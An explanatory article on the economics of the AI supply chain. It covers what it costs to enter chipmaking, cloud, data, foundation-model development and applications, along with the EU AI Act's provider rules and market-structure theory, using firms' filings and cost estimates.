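# Upstream and downstream in the AI industry: what it costs to enter each side, and which firms do

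## What do "upstream" and "downstream" mean in AI?

Economists use "upstream" and "downstream" to place firms along a supply chain. An upstream firm makes an input, such as steel, and a downstream firm turns it into something closer to what the final customer wants, such as a car. In artificial intelligence (AI), upstream firms supply chips, data centres and cloud computing, training data, and foundation models. Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that can serve as the base for many products. Downstream firms use these inputs in products and services, or to run a business.

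The distinction has mattered more since late 2022, when ChatGPT brought generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) to a wide public. A small software firm can now rent a foundation model instead of training one. In *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI*, Cen, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) expected this to increase the number of downstream firms, but left open whether many new firms would become suppliers.

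### From a chip to a contract

*Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, divides the chain into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) keeps the five layers but renames some of them, listing compute, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. A contract-review tool, which helps a company's lawyers find the risky clauses in a draft, draws on all five.

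The calculations run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which can perform thousands of computations at once. Compute covers these chips and the circuit boards, servers and networking equipment around them. Infrastructure covers the data centres that house the chips and the cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, that rent out time on them. A model that handles contracts needs an enormous quantity of general text, both public and privately owned, and usually needs people to label examples and grade answers. Firms that sell datasets, labelling or the software for handling them make up the data-tools layer.

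Before any lawyer uses the contract tool, a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic uses chips and data for training, the computation that creates the model. The tool's vendor then writes the application, which sends a lease to the model with instructions, compares the answer with the client's standard terms and shows the lawyer which clauses to worry about. Each lease requires new computation, called inference, so the tool needs chips and data centres for as long as people use it. Most vendors have API access, which means that they rent the model over the internet and pay by use. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters a firm can download and run on whichever machines it chooses.

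Compute, infrastructure, data tools and models are upstream. Gambacorta and Shreeti call them "input layers", as against the user-facing applications at the end of the chain. The vendor of the contract tool is downstream, and so is the company whose lawyers use it, although the BIS scheme has no layer for that company. (The vocabulary can mislead in one small way. Diagrams of the AI "stack" tend to put chips at the bottom and applications on top, so upstream is down the page.)

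### Where the border blurs

Suppose the vendor downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on a hundred thousand annotated contracts. This is fine-tuning, and people disagree about whether it is upstream or downstream. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, call anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a foundation model a "downstream developer". Rishabh and Shreeti used a language model to help sort companies into layers, and their instructions listed fine-tuning under models, which is upstream. A vendor that describes itself as a maker of contract software would probably still be classified under applications. A firm that sells fine-tuned models to other firms could be classified as either upstream or downstream.

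Toolmakers are also hard to classify. The data-tools layer includes labelling services, databases and software for monitoring a model once customers are using it. Such software is upstream because it is an input, but starting a firm to write it looks much more like starting an application firm than building a data centre. Cen and colleagues call components of this sort "midstream". Their example is a model that summarises résumés, which the maker of a hiring tool might buy rather than work out how to get the same result from a general model.

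Some companies operate both upstream and downstream. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) maps the twenty largest AI firms and finds Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, along with China's Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, in most or all of the supply chain's five layers. It uses a broad definition, counting a firm as active in a layer if it sells there or builds there for its own use. Under a stricter count that excludes internal use, the listed American giants still expanded from about two layers each in the early 2000s to three to four by 2020–24. Model developers also sell applications. ChatGPT, for example, runs on a model that its maker trained.

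Rishabh and Shreeti deal with this by giving each firm a primary role, based on its core business, and a secondary role where needed. They acknowledge that the classification is partly subjective. For example, they put the Indian IT-services companies Wipro and HCL Technologies in infrastructure because it was the closest fit, though their work is more like consulting than running a cloud. Counting firms by primary role places a company like Alphabet in only one layer and misses its moves into the others.

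### Three kinds of "AI firm"

The phrase "AI firm" can mean a firm that develops AI, sells a product built on AI, or only uses AI in its own operations. This ambiguity distorts statistics on new firms more than the confusion discussed above.

| Kind of firm | In the contract example | In the BIS data | Under the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develops AI | The company that trained the foundation model | AI producer, models layer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
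| Sells a product built on AI | The vendor of the review tool | AI producer, applications layer | Provider of an AI system |
| Only uses AI | A manufacturer whose lawyers use the tool | AI user, left out | Deployer |

Rishabh and Shreeti started with every firm tagged under AI, big data or cloud in PitchBook, a commercial database of companies and investments. After removing the many firms that merely use AI, they had 1,246 "AI producers" in 32 economies. But "producer" covers both chip designers and healthcare start-ups, so the number of producers could rise because of application firms alone, without a boom in AI development.

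Firms that use AI are even easier to miscount as AI companies. Two accountants who start their own practice because a chatbot can handle their correspondence are new entrants, and AI helped them enter, but their practice is not an AI company. Researchers who study American start-ups call firms "AI-native" if their products depend on generative AI and "AI-enabled" if they use it in their operations. A firm can be both. Companies also often hold several of the legal roles at once, as the law firm Mayer Brown observed in *EU AI Act News* (2026).

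### Costs, barriers and what counts as entry

A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm sells, while a variable cost rises with each unit sold. If a firm has fixed costs *F*, sells *q* units and spends *v* on each, its average cost per unit is *F*/*q* + *v*.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that training a model costs $100 million and running it costs 2 cents per contract. The average cost is about $100 per contract at a million contracts and 12 cents at a billion. Suppose also that the vendor of the review tool spends $1 million on software and pays the model's owner 50 cents per contract. The vendor's average cost is $1.50 at a million contracts and still slightly over 50 cents at a billion, because it pays the fee on every contract. API access has converted most of what would have been a fixed cost into a variable one. This lets the vendor start small, but makes its costs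 depend on the model owner's prices. Frost and colleagues describe the upstream half of this pattern when they write that building the layers takes large upfront investment while unit costs can fall with scale.

A sunk cost is spending that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Some fixed costs are more sunk than others. A failed developer can resell its GPUs at a loss, but it cannot recover what it spent on electricity and rented computing time for a model that found no buyers. Sunk costs deter newcomers because an established firm has already paid its own and can keep selling even if the price falls almost to its variable cost. A newcomer has to expect such a low price before it commits its money.

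An entry barrier is any cost or condition that keeps new firms out of a market. In AI, the main candidates are capital, expertise, and access to inputs or customers. Some economists reserve the term for costs that newcomers bear but incumbents never did, but the broader meaning is more useful for asking why some firms enter and others don't.

"Entry" can also be measured in two ways, by the number of new firms or by the money invested in them, and the two can give opposite results. If a thousand new application firms raise $1 million each and one new model developer raises $10 billion, almost all the new firms are downstream, but the one upstream firm has raised ten times as much as the rest combined. The BIS data show a similar difference between number and value among existing firms. Israel has 42 AI producers and Taiwan, which the BIS lists as Chinese Taipei, has 20. Yet Taiwan ranks fourth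 in the world by the combined value of its producers, which is more than twice its GDP, and Israel is outside the top ten.

Rishabh and Shreeti's dataset is unsuitable for counting entrants because it leaves out every firm valued at $500 million or less, which includes nearly every firm in its first years.

### The legal line in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes the distinction between models and applications a legal one. The provider of a general-purpose AI model (roughly, a foundation model) is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can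 generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers must document the model for the authorities and for downstream firms, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and requires the provider to evaluate it and report serious incidents, among other duties.

A vendor that rents such a model for its contract tool does not become the model's provider. At most, it is the provider of an AI system, with separate duties. However, if a developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market and a vendor builds it into a tool sold there anyway, the vendor counts as the model's provider, even if it trained nothing. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that keeping a model in-house does not always avoid a provider's duties either. The European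 Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a firm uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service it offers others, or that affect people's rights.

The Act contains no test for when fine-tuning a model makes a firm a provider, so the Commission issued one in July 2025. A firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

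To reach the one-third compute threshold through ordinary fine-tuning, a vendor would have to train on about a third as much data as the original developer did. This is because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and each contract is 10,000 tokens long, the vendor would need about 500 million contracts. A vendor with a million contracts, which is a large collection, would reach 0.2% of the threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications may qualify at present and describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking.

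Developers often keep their training compute secret. A firm that modifies a model and neither knows nor can estimate the original's training compute uses a fallback threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original carries systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not. For the largest models, the fallback sets a lower limit than the actual figure would. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a firm that knows this may use up to 2 × 10²⁵ before it becomes a provider, while a firm relying on the fallback may use only a sixth of that.

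The rule still stood in late 2026. Mayer Brown's list of the amendments to the Act that applied from July includes no change to it. The guidelines that contain the rule are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not settle whether several smaller modifications count together towards the one-third threshold. If a vendor fine-tunes a model through an API, which leaves the developer in control of the parameters, the developer may count as the modifier.

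Whether a firm counts as a model provider has mattered financially since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A modifier that becomes a provider mostly has to document only its own changes and added data, but if the original model carries systemic risk, the heavier duties apply to the modifier too. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the one-third threshold is deliberately high so that most developers can build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. A provider's duties are largely a fixed cost, and the threshold keeps that cost away from almost every firm that enters downstream.

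## What does it take to build a foundation model?

By 2025, developers of frontier models, the most capable of the day, were each spending billions of dollars a year, only a small part of it on training the models they released. The rest went to experiments, abandoned training runs, salaries, data and the computing needed to answer users' requests. Press reports often quote the cost of a single training run, which makes entry look much cheaper than it is.

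### The final run and the experiments before it

The final run is the computation that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, price such runs for the research organisation Epoch AI with a simple formula:

cost = *C* ÷ (*P* × *U* × 3,600) × *r*

*C* is the total computation in FLOP, *P* the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, *U* the utilisation, or share of that peak the run achieves, and *r* the hourly price of renting the chip. Nvidia's H800 has a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, would need about 11 million chip-hours and cost about $22 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15% to 35% and hourly prices of $1.50 to $3, so the run could cost from $12 million to $56 million.

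The record cost of a training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch's database. That estimate covers hardware wear and energy during the run, but leaves out all the work the developer did beforehand to find out what to run.

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final training runs. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Each company's total R&D computing bill was therefore roughly 4 to 10 times what it spent on final runs. The rest went to smaller trials, synthetic data (model-generated text used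 to train other models) and models that the companies never released.

MiniMax's share is uncertain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12%. These figures are also shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic performed, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

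### Staff, data and serving users

Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 expenses of the developers MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. The figures for MiniMax cover nine months and those for Z.ai cover six, and both come from the companies' listing documents. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's projections, and they combine staff costs with other costs.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
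|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D computing | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. About $19 billion of that spending went on R&D, including researchers' pay, according to the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (2026) in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*. OpenAI therefore spent almost one and a half times its revenue on R&D.

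Data is the hardest item to price because developers rarely report it separately. Text from the open web is free to collect, but using it can lead to legal costs. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The Information reported that month that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion in the following year on reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks used to train models. Followers appear to spend far less. Over nine months, MiniMax spent $86 million on everything other than computing and staff, including marketing and any data it bought.

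Serving users is the cost that rises as a model succeeds. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on it in the first half of 2026, 135% more than a year earlier, while revenue rose about fourteenfold to $16.3 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Kahn also reports $9.7 billion for R&D computing, but this is probably the entire R&D budget, including salaries, because Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses for those six months totaled only $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments*). If all of the $2.4 billion was computing, about $6.5 billion, or nearly three quarters of the computing bill, went to something other than serving paying customers, presumably mostly R&D.

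Computing costs are also rising very fast. Anthropic's computing cost $433 million in all of 2023 (Epoch AI, *The finances of AI*), $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and $9.86 billion in the third (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which it split about evenly between R&D and inference (Epoch AI, 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*).

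Buyers without long contracts pay more for computing. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company attributed the loss mainly to a $2 billion charge for its donation-matching programme and to $5 billion of short-term computing, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year agreements. A new developer that can't yet sign for ten years ahead has to buy all its computing on short-term terms.

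### What Anthropic has promised to pay

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public. According to Rijo, Anthropic left blank the total cost of the computing it had committed to buy, so journalists added up different sets of contracts and published very different totals. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) put the total at $441 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the blogger Mowshowitz, put it at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic supplied a total in an amendment on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

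| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | The 70% that Anthropic cannot cancel of seven contracts worth $630 billion | Tully |
| $475 billion | Purchases of cloud computing | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | Deals worth $417 billion, plus $125–150 billion of capacity that starts in 2028–31 | Forlini |
| Up to $750 billion | The $475 billion of cloud purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
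| Roughly $800 billion | All computing commitments, in round figures | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, in the amendment of 2 November | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | The same, in the amendment of 10 November | EconoTimes |

Even the $895.4 billion is incomplete, because Sean points out that Anthropic's table of obligations omits the $125–150 billion of later capacity the company expects to buy from Google. Forlini's much smaller total includes that capacity.

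None of these sums is the price of building a model, and much of the $900.9 billion will pay for serving customers Anthropic hasn't yet won. Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest spread over 2031 to 2045. The contracts make rented capacity close to a sunk cost, because Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion between them whether or not it uses the capacity. But many of its own customers can cut their usage or leave at little or no notice. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows what its revenue will be, and that it plans around a scenario near the tenth percentile of its growth forecasts.

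Suppliers accept promises on this scale only from a buyer that looks able to keep them. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion. It had therefore used only about $10 billion of investors' money, on net, to reach the frontier, because revenue covered much of its spending. Tully found that its capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, because it rents nearly all its hardware. In November it priced its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). The sale closed two days later, and the 1.1 billion shares sold by the company itself raised about $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Investors also bought shares in a private placement that closed at the same time.

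### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known case for cheap entry is the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In its December 2024 technical report on its V3 model, DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said this excluded earlier research and experiments.

The figure is believable for what it covers. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), that takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in 2.788 million chip-hours, DeepSeek's chips had to run at about a third of their standard peak speed, which is good but within Denain and Wu's range. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at lower precision, which the chips handle faster.

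DeepSeek's total spending was much higher than the published cost of V3's final run, though nobody outside the company knows by how much. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the published figure. That comparison overstates the cost of V3, because servers last for several years and are used to train many models, and DeepSeek shared hardware with the hedge fund that owns it. If V3's final run took the same share of R&D computing as the runs of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the computing behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million, excluding salaries. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for training its reasoning model R1 covers even less of the development cost, since R1 started from a finished V3.

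MiniMax and Z.ai are probably a better guide to what a follower needs. At the rate in their 2025 accounts, MiniMax was spending about $420 million a year in total and Z.ai about $620 million. Each figure is between one eightieth and one fiftieth of OpenAI's expenses, but far more than almost any application start-up could raise.

### People who have done it before

Training at scale takes skills that a newcomer can't buy with the chips. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, its engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Engineers have to work out whether a problem comes from a broken chip, flawed data or a badly chosen setting, and decide whether to restart from an earlier checkpoint or carry on. Developers publish some of this knowledge, but people learn much of it on the job, and few companies have had a large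 enough cluster to learn on.

Pay suggests how scarce such people are. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few very senior people had received anything like that. Later that summer the *New York Times* reported that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. These extreme cases are a poor guide to an ordinary engineer's salary, but a single package of that size equals about four fifths of what MiniMax spent in nine months.

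There seems to be no reliable count of the people who have led a large training run, but the author lists on papers give a rough idea. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, and Meta's 2023 paper on the first LLaMA had 14. Some of them went on to start competitors. GPT-3's first author, Tom Brown, co-founded Anthropic with fellow author Dario Amodei, and two of LLaMA's authors co-founded the French developer Mistral. Author lists are an imprecise measure because they include people with minor roles and omit those at companies that publish nothing. Still, they suggest that in 2023 at most hundreds of people had first-hand experience of a large training run, and considerably fewer had led one.

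The pool has grown since. DeepSeek's V3 report alone has around 200 authors, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company relied largely on recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities. Expertise is still a serious barrier, but a capable team seems able to acquire it in a year or two if it has the chips to practise on. The barrier is probably highest at the frontier, where there are no published methods to follow.

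### A rising frontier and cheaper catching up

The cost of building a frontier model has grown for a decade. In a 2024 study of 45 frontier models, Epoch AI found that the cost of the final training run rose 2.4-fold a year. Total computing budgets have recently grown faster, about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, because experiments and inference have grown too.

The cost of matching a given past capability falls over time, and better algorithms are probably the largest reason. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold saving each year. The computation that a dollar buys also doubles every two years or so as chips get cheaper, a further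 1.4-fold gain each year. Together these trends imply that the cost falls roughly fourfold a year, so a capability that cost $100 million to train would cost about $25 million a year later and $6 million after two years.

Small developers may not get the full saving. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested the main innovations in experiments and found that much of the gain grows with scale, and that progress for small models had been far slower than the headline rate.

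The third reason is that followers can learn from other developers' models. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which saves some of the work of finding good training data. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way. Followers can also read the leaders' papers, study how their models behave, or gain confidence from knowing that something is possible. Denain and Wu reasoned that a follower should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its R&D computing on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to tell whether it holds generally.

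Suppose the frontier run becomes 2.4 times as expensive each year, while the cost of any fixed capability falls fourfold. Today's frontier run then costs 2.4 times as much as last year's did, and last year's capability costs a quarter as much to reach as it did then. Matching the frontier of a year ago therefore costs about a tenth as much as today's frontier run. Matching the frontier of two years ago costs about 1% as much, but matching that of four months ago costs nearly half as much, before any saving from distillation.

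The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). By this arithmetic, staying that close is expensive, and a follower that keeps its lag constant sees its costs grow 2.4-fold a year, as the leader's do. Catching up is cheap only for a firm that settles for a capability its customers could already rent elsewhere.

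In 2023 a Google engineer wrote in a leaked memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", because open developers were improving models so cheaply. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj replied in *Old Moats for New Models* that a few firms would probably still dominate. They agreed that patents and secrecy would not keep innovative rivals out for long, but argued that control over complementary assets would. These are the things a firm needs in order to profit from what it knows, and the paper lists six: computing, the capacity to serve models, safety procedures, benchmarks, non-public data, and user feedback. The narrow gap between open and closed models supports their view that secrecy is a weak barrier, and Anthropic's contracts support their view that computing is a strong one. Safety procedures and benchmarks look like weaker barriers, since MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the stock market without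 any evident advantage in either.

### Does a bigger market make room for more developers?

Even if AI becomes a much larger business, more firms won't necessarily build foundation models. The economist John Sutton explained why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991).

Start with a market in which customers spend a total of *S*, whatever the price, and every firm must sink *F* to enter. In Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to sell while taking its rivals' output as given. With *n* identical firms, this leads to a profit margin of 1/*n* of the price. Each firm also has 1/*n* of the sales, so it earns *S*/*n*² before paying the entry cost. New firms come in as long as *S*/*n*² is greater than *F*, and entry stops at about

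*n* = √(*S*/*F*)

If the market size *S* is $100 billion and the sunk cost of entry *F* is $1 billion, the market supports ten firms, each earning exactly enough to recover its entry cost. If *F* is $25 billion, it supports two. If *F* stays at $1 billion and the market quadruples to $400 billion, the number of firms doubles to twenty.

Sutton argued that in some industries *F* rises with the size of the market. A salt producer needs a plant of a certain size and gains little by spending more, so *F* is exogenous, meaning that technology fixes it. A soft-drinks company can win customers from its rivals by spending more on advertising. A better brand or product wins more customers in a larger market, so every firm has reason to spend more as the market grows. *F* is then endogenous, meaning that the firms choose it. If *F* settles at 4% of *S*, the formula gives √25, or five firms, at any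 market size. Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries across six countries and found that large markets had many small firms where advertising was low but remained concentrated where it was high.

In AI, model quality would have the role that advertising has in other industries. This would be true only if customers strongly prefer the better model, and some evidence suggests they do. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, although some of their models are only months behind. Low prices in China and distrust of Chinese suppliers abroad must explain part of the revenue gap.

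*F* seems to rise with the market, judging by Anthropic's accounts. Its R&D computing cost $4.1 billion in 2025, and its computing other than for paying customers ran at about $13 billion a year in the first half of 2026. That spending roughly tripled while annualized revenue rose sevenfold, so *F* grew more slowly than revenue. If that relation held for the whole industry, a tenfold larger market would support only about 1.6 times as many developers. In the third quarter, however, the whole computing bill rose 77% while revenue rose 47%. One company's accounts over less than two years can't establish the exact relation, but they look much more like those of the soft drink industry, where *F* rises with the market, than those of the salt industry, where it doesn't.

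The number of firms fits less well. Epoch AI tracks five developers with very large computing fleets: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. At the end of 2025, their fleets ranged from the equivalent of about 0.6 million Nvidia H100 chips at SpaceXAI to 1.7 million at OpenAI. Counting developers a few months behind, most of them Chinese, there may be about ten near the frontier. In 2023, when the market was tiny, nobody matched OpenAI's GPT-4 for most of a year. The number of developers has grown with the market, which we would not expect if *F* simply kept pace with *S*.

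Yet the formula suggests that this many firms can't all be covering their costs. For five firms to recover $13 billion a year each, customers would have to spend 25 times that, or $325 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $17.5 billion in 2025, less than OpenAI's R&D budget. Anthropic's sales alone were running at $68 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, so $325 billion is no longer absurd. But the present number of developers reflects how large investors expect the market to become. Google and Meta can also pay for their models out of advertising profits, which the formula leaves out.

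Sutton's theory describes the structure an industry reaches once firms have to recover their sunk costs, and AI hasn't reached that point. On this evidence, the most likely outcome is a split between a few heavy spenders and a fringe of firms that sell a plainer product cheaply, as Sutton observed in food and drink. In AI, the fringe would be developers that spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year to keep their models within months of the leaders' models. Its size depends on how many customers are satisfied with last year's model and whether the leaders find a way to stop others from training on their models' outputs.

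## What does it take to enter computing and data supply?

Most model developers rent their computing and buy much of their training data. Some of the firms that supply them cost far more to start than others. CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of Nvidia chips, had raised about $14.5 billion in debt and equity by the end of 2024, when its annual revenue was $1.9 billion. Surge AI, which hires people to write and grade training examples, had revenue of more than $1 billion that year and had never taken money from outside investors. Chip designers also need manufacturing capacity, which even a well-funded firm may be unable to get because other firms have already booked it.

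### Designing a chip and getting it made

The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates that designing a large chip at the 5-nanometre generation, which includes Nvidia's H100, costs about $540 million. A start-up can spend less by designing a simpler chip or licensing parts of the design, but it spends the money before its first sale and recovers little if the chip sells poorly. The British designer Graphcore raised about $700 million, had revenue of $2.7 million in 2022 and sold itself to SoftBank in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million.

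The same design cost is minor for a company that buys chips in bulk. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, so a customer who spends $1 billion with Nvidia pays about $750 million more than the products cost to make. If that customer could make an equally good chip at the same production cost, a $540 million design would pay for itself once it replaced about $720 million of Nvidia purchases. The real break-even point is higher, because first attempts are usually worse than Nvidia's chips and design partners such as Broadcom also take a margin. But the largest cloud companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on chips, which is why they have become Nvidia's main challengers.

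Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70% and the projected share of custom chips in 2026 server shipments at 27.8%. A year earlier, Gambacorta and Shreeti had put Nvidia's share at more than 90%. Their figure seems to cover only GPUs, which excludes most custom chips, so Nvidia's share has probably fallen by less than the difference between the two figures.

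Nvidia, Google and AMD depend on other companies' factories. An AI chip combines a processor, usually made by Taiwan's TSMC, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. TSMC then joins the two in a step called advanced packaging. The table uses TrendForce's shares for contract chipmaking, from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). The memory shares come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), and the estimate for advanced processors comes from Epoch AI.

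| Input | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Contract chipmaking of all kinds, April–June 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, China's SMIC 5.4% |
| Capacity for the most advanced processors, 2024–25 | TSMC about 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory, April–June 2026 | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% |

Almost no start-up could become a manufacturer, since a leading-edge factory costs $20 billion or more. A chip start-up therefore has to wait for capacity at existing manufacturers, and some waits are longer than others. Phones and laptops also use advanced processors, so a chip start-up could outbid some of those buyers for wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. A wafer costs roughly $17,500 to $20,000 and yields dozens of AI processors.

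Packaging and memory are much harder to get. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. TSMC's packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 but still fell short of demand. Nvidia had reportedly reserved more than half of TSMC's 2026 packaging capacity (Zuhair, *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*).

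Nvidia has also been buying further ahead. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). They later rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, an increase that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, attributed mainly to memory, according to Jon Peddie Research. By October 2026 they had reached $390 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Commitments therefore grew nearly eightfold in a year, while Nvidia's revenue doubled. Higher prices must account for part of the increase. Counterpoint Research found that the market for DRAM, the type of memory from which HBM is built, grew 385% in the year to mid-2026, far more than factories could have added in volume.

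The software barrier affects some entrants more than others. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, a platform that works only on those chips and has become the industry standard. A rival must either run its customers' existing programs or charge so little that rewriting them is worthwhile. Google can assign engineers to rewrite programs for its own chips, but a start-up can't do that for thousands of small customers. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 472 mentions of AMD's chips in research papers in 2026, up from 251 a year earlier, but found that researchers still mostly name Nvidia's. Coding models are good at rewriting programs for different chips, so the barrier may fall faster than it has so far.

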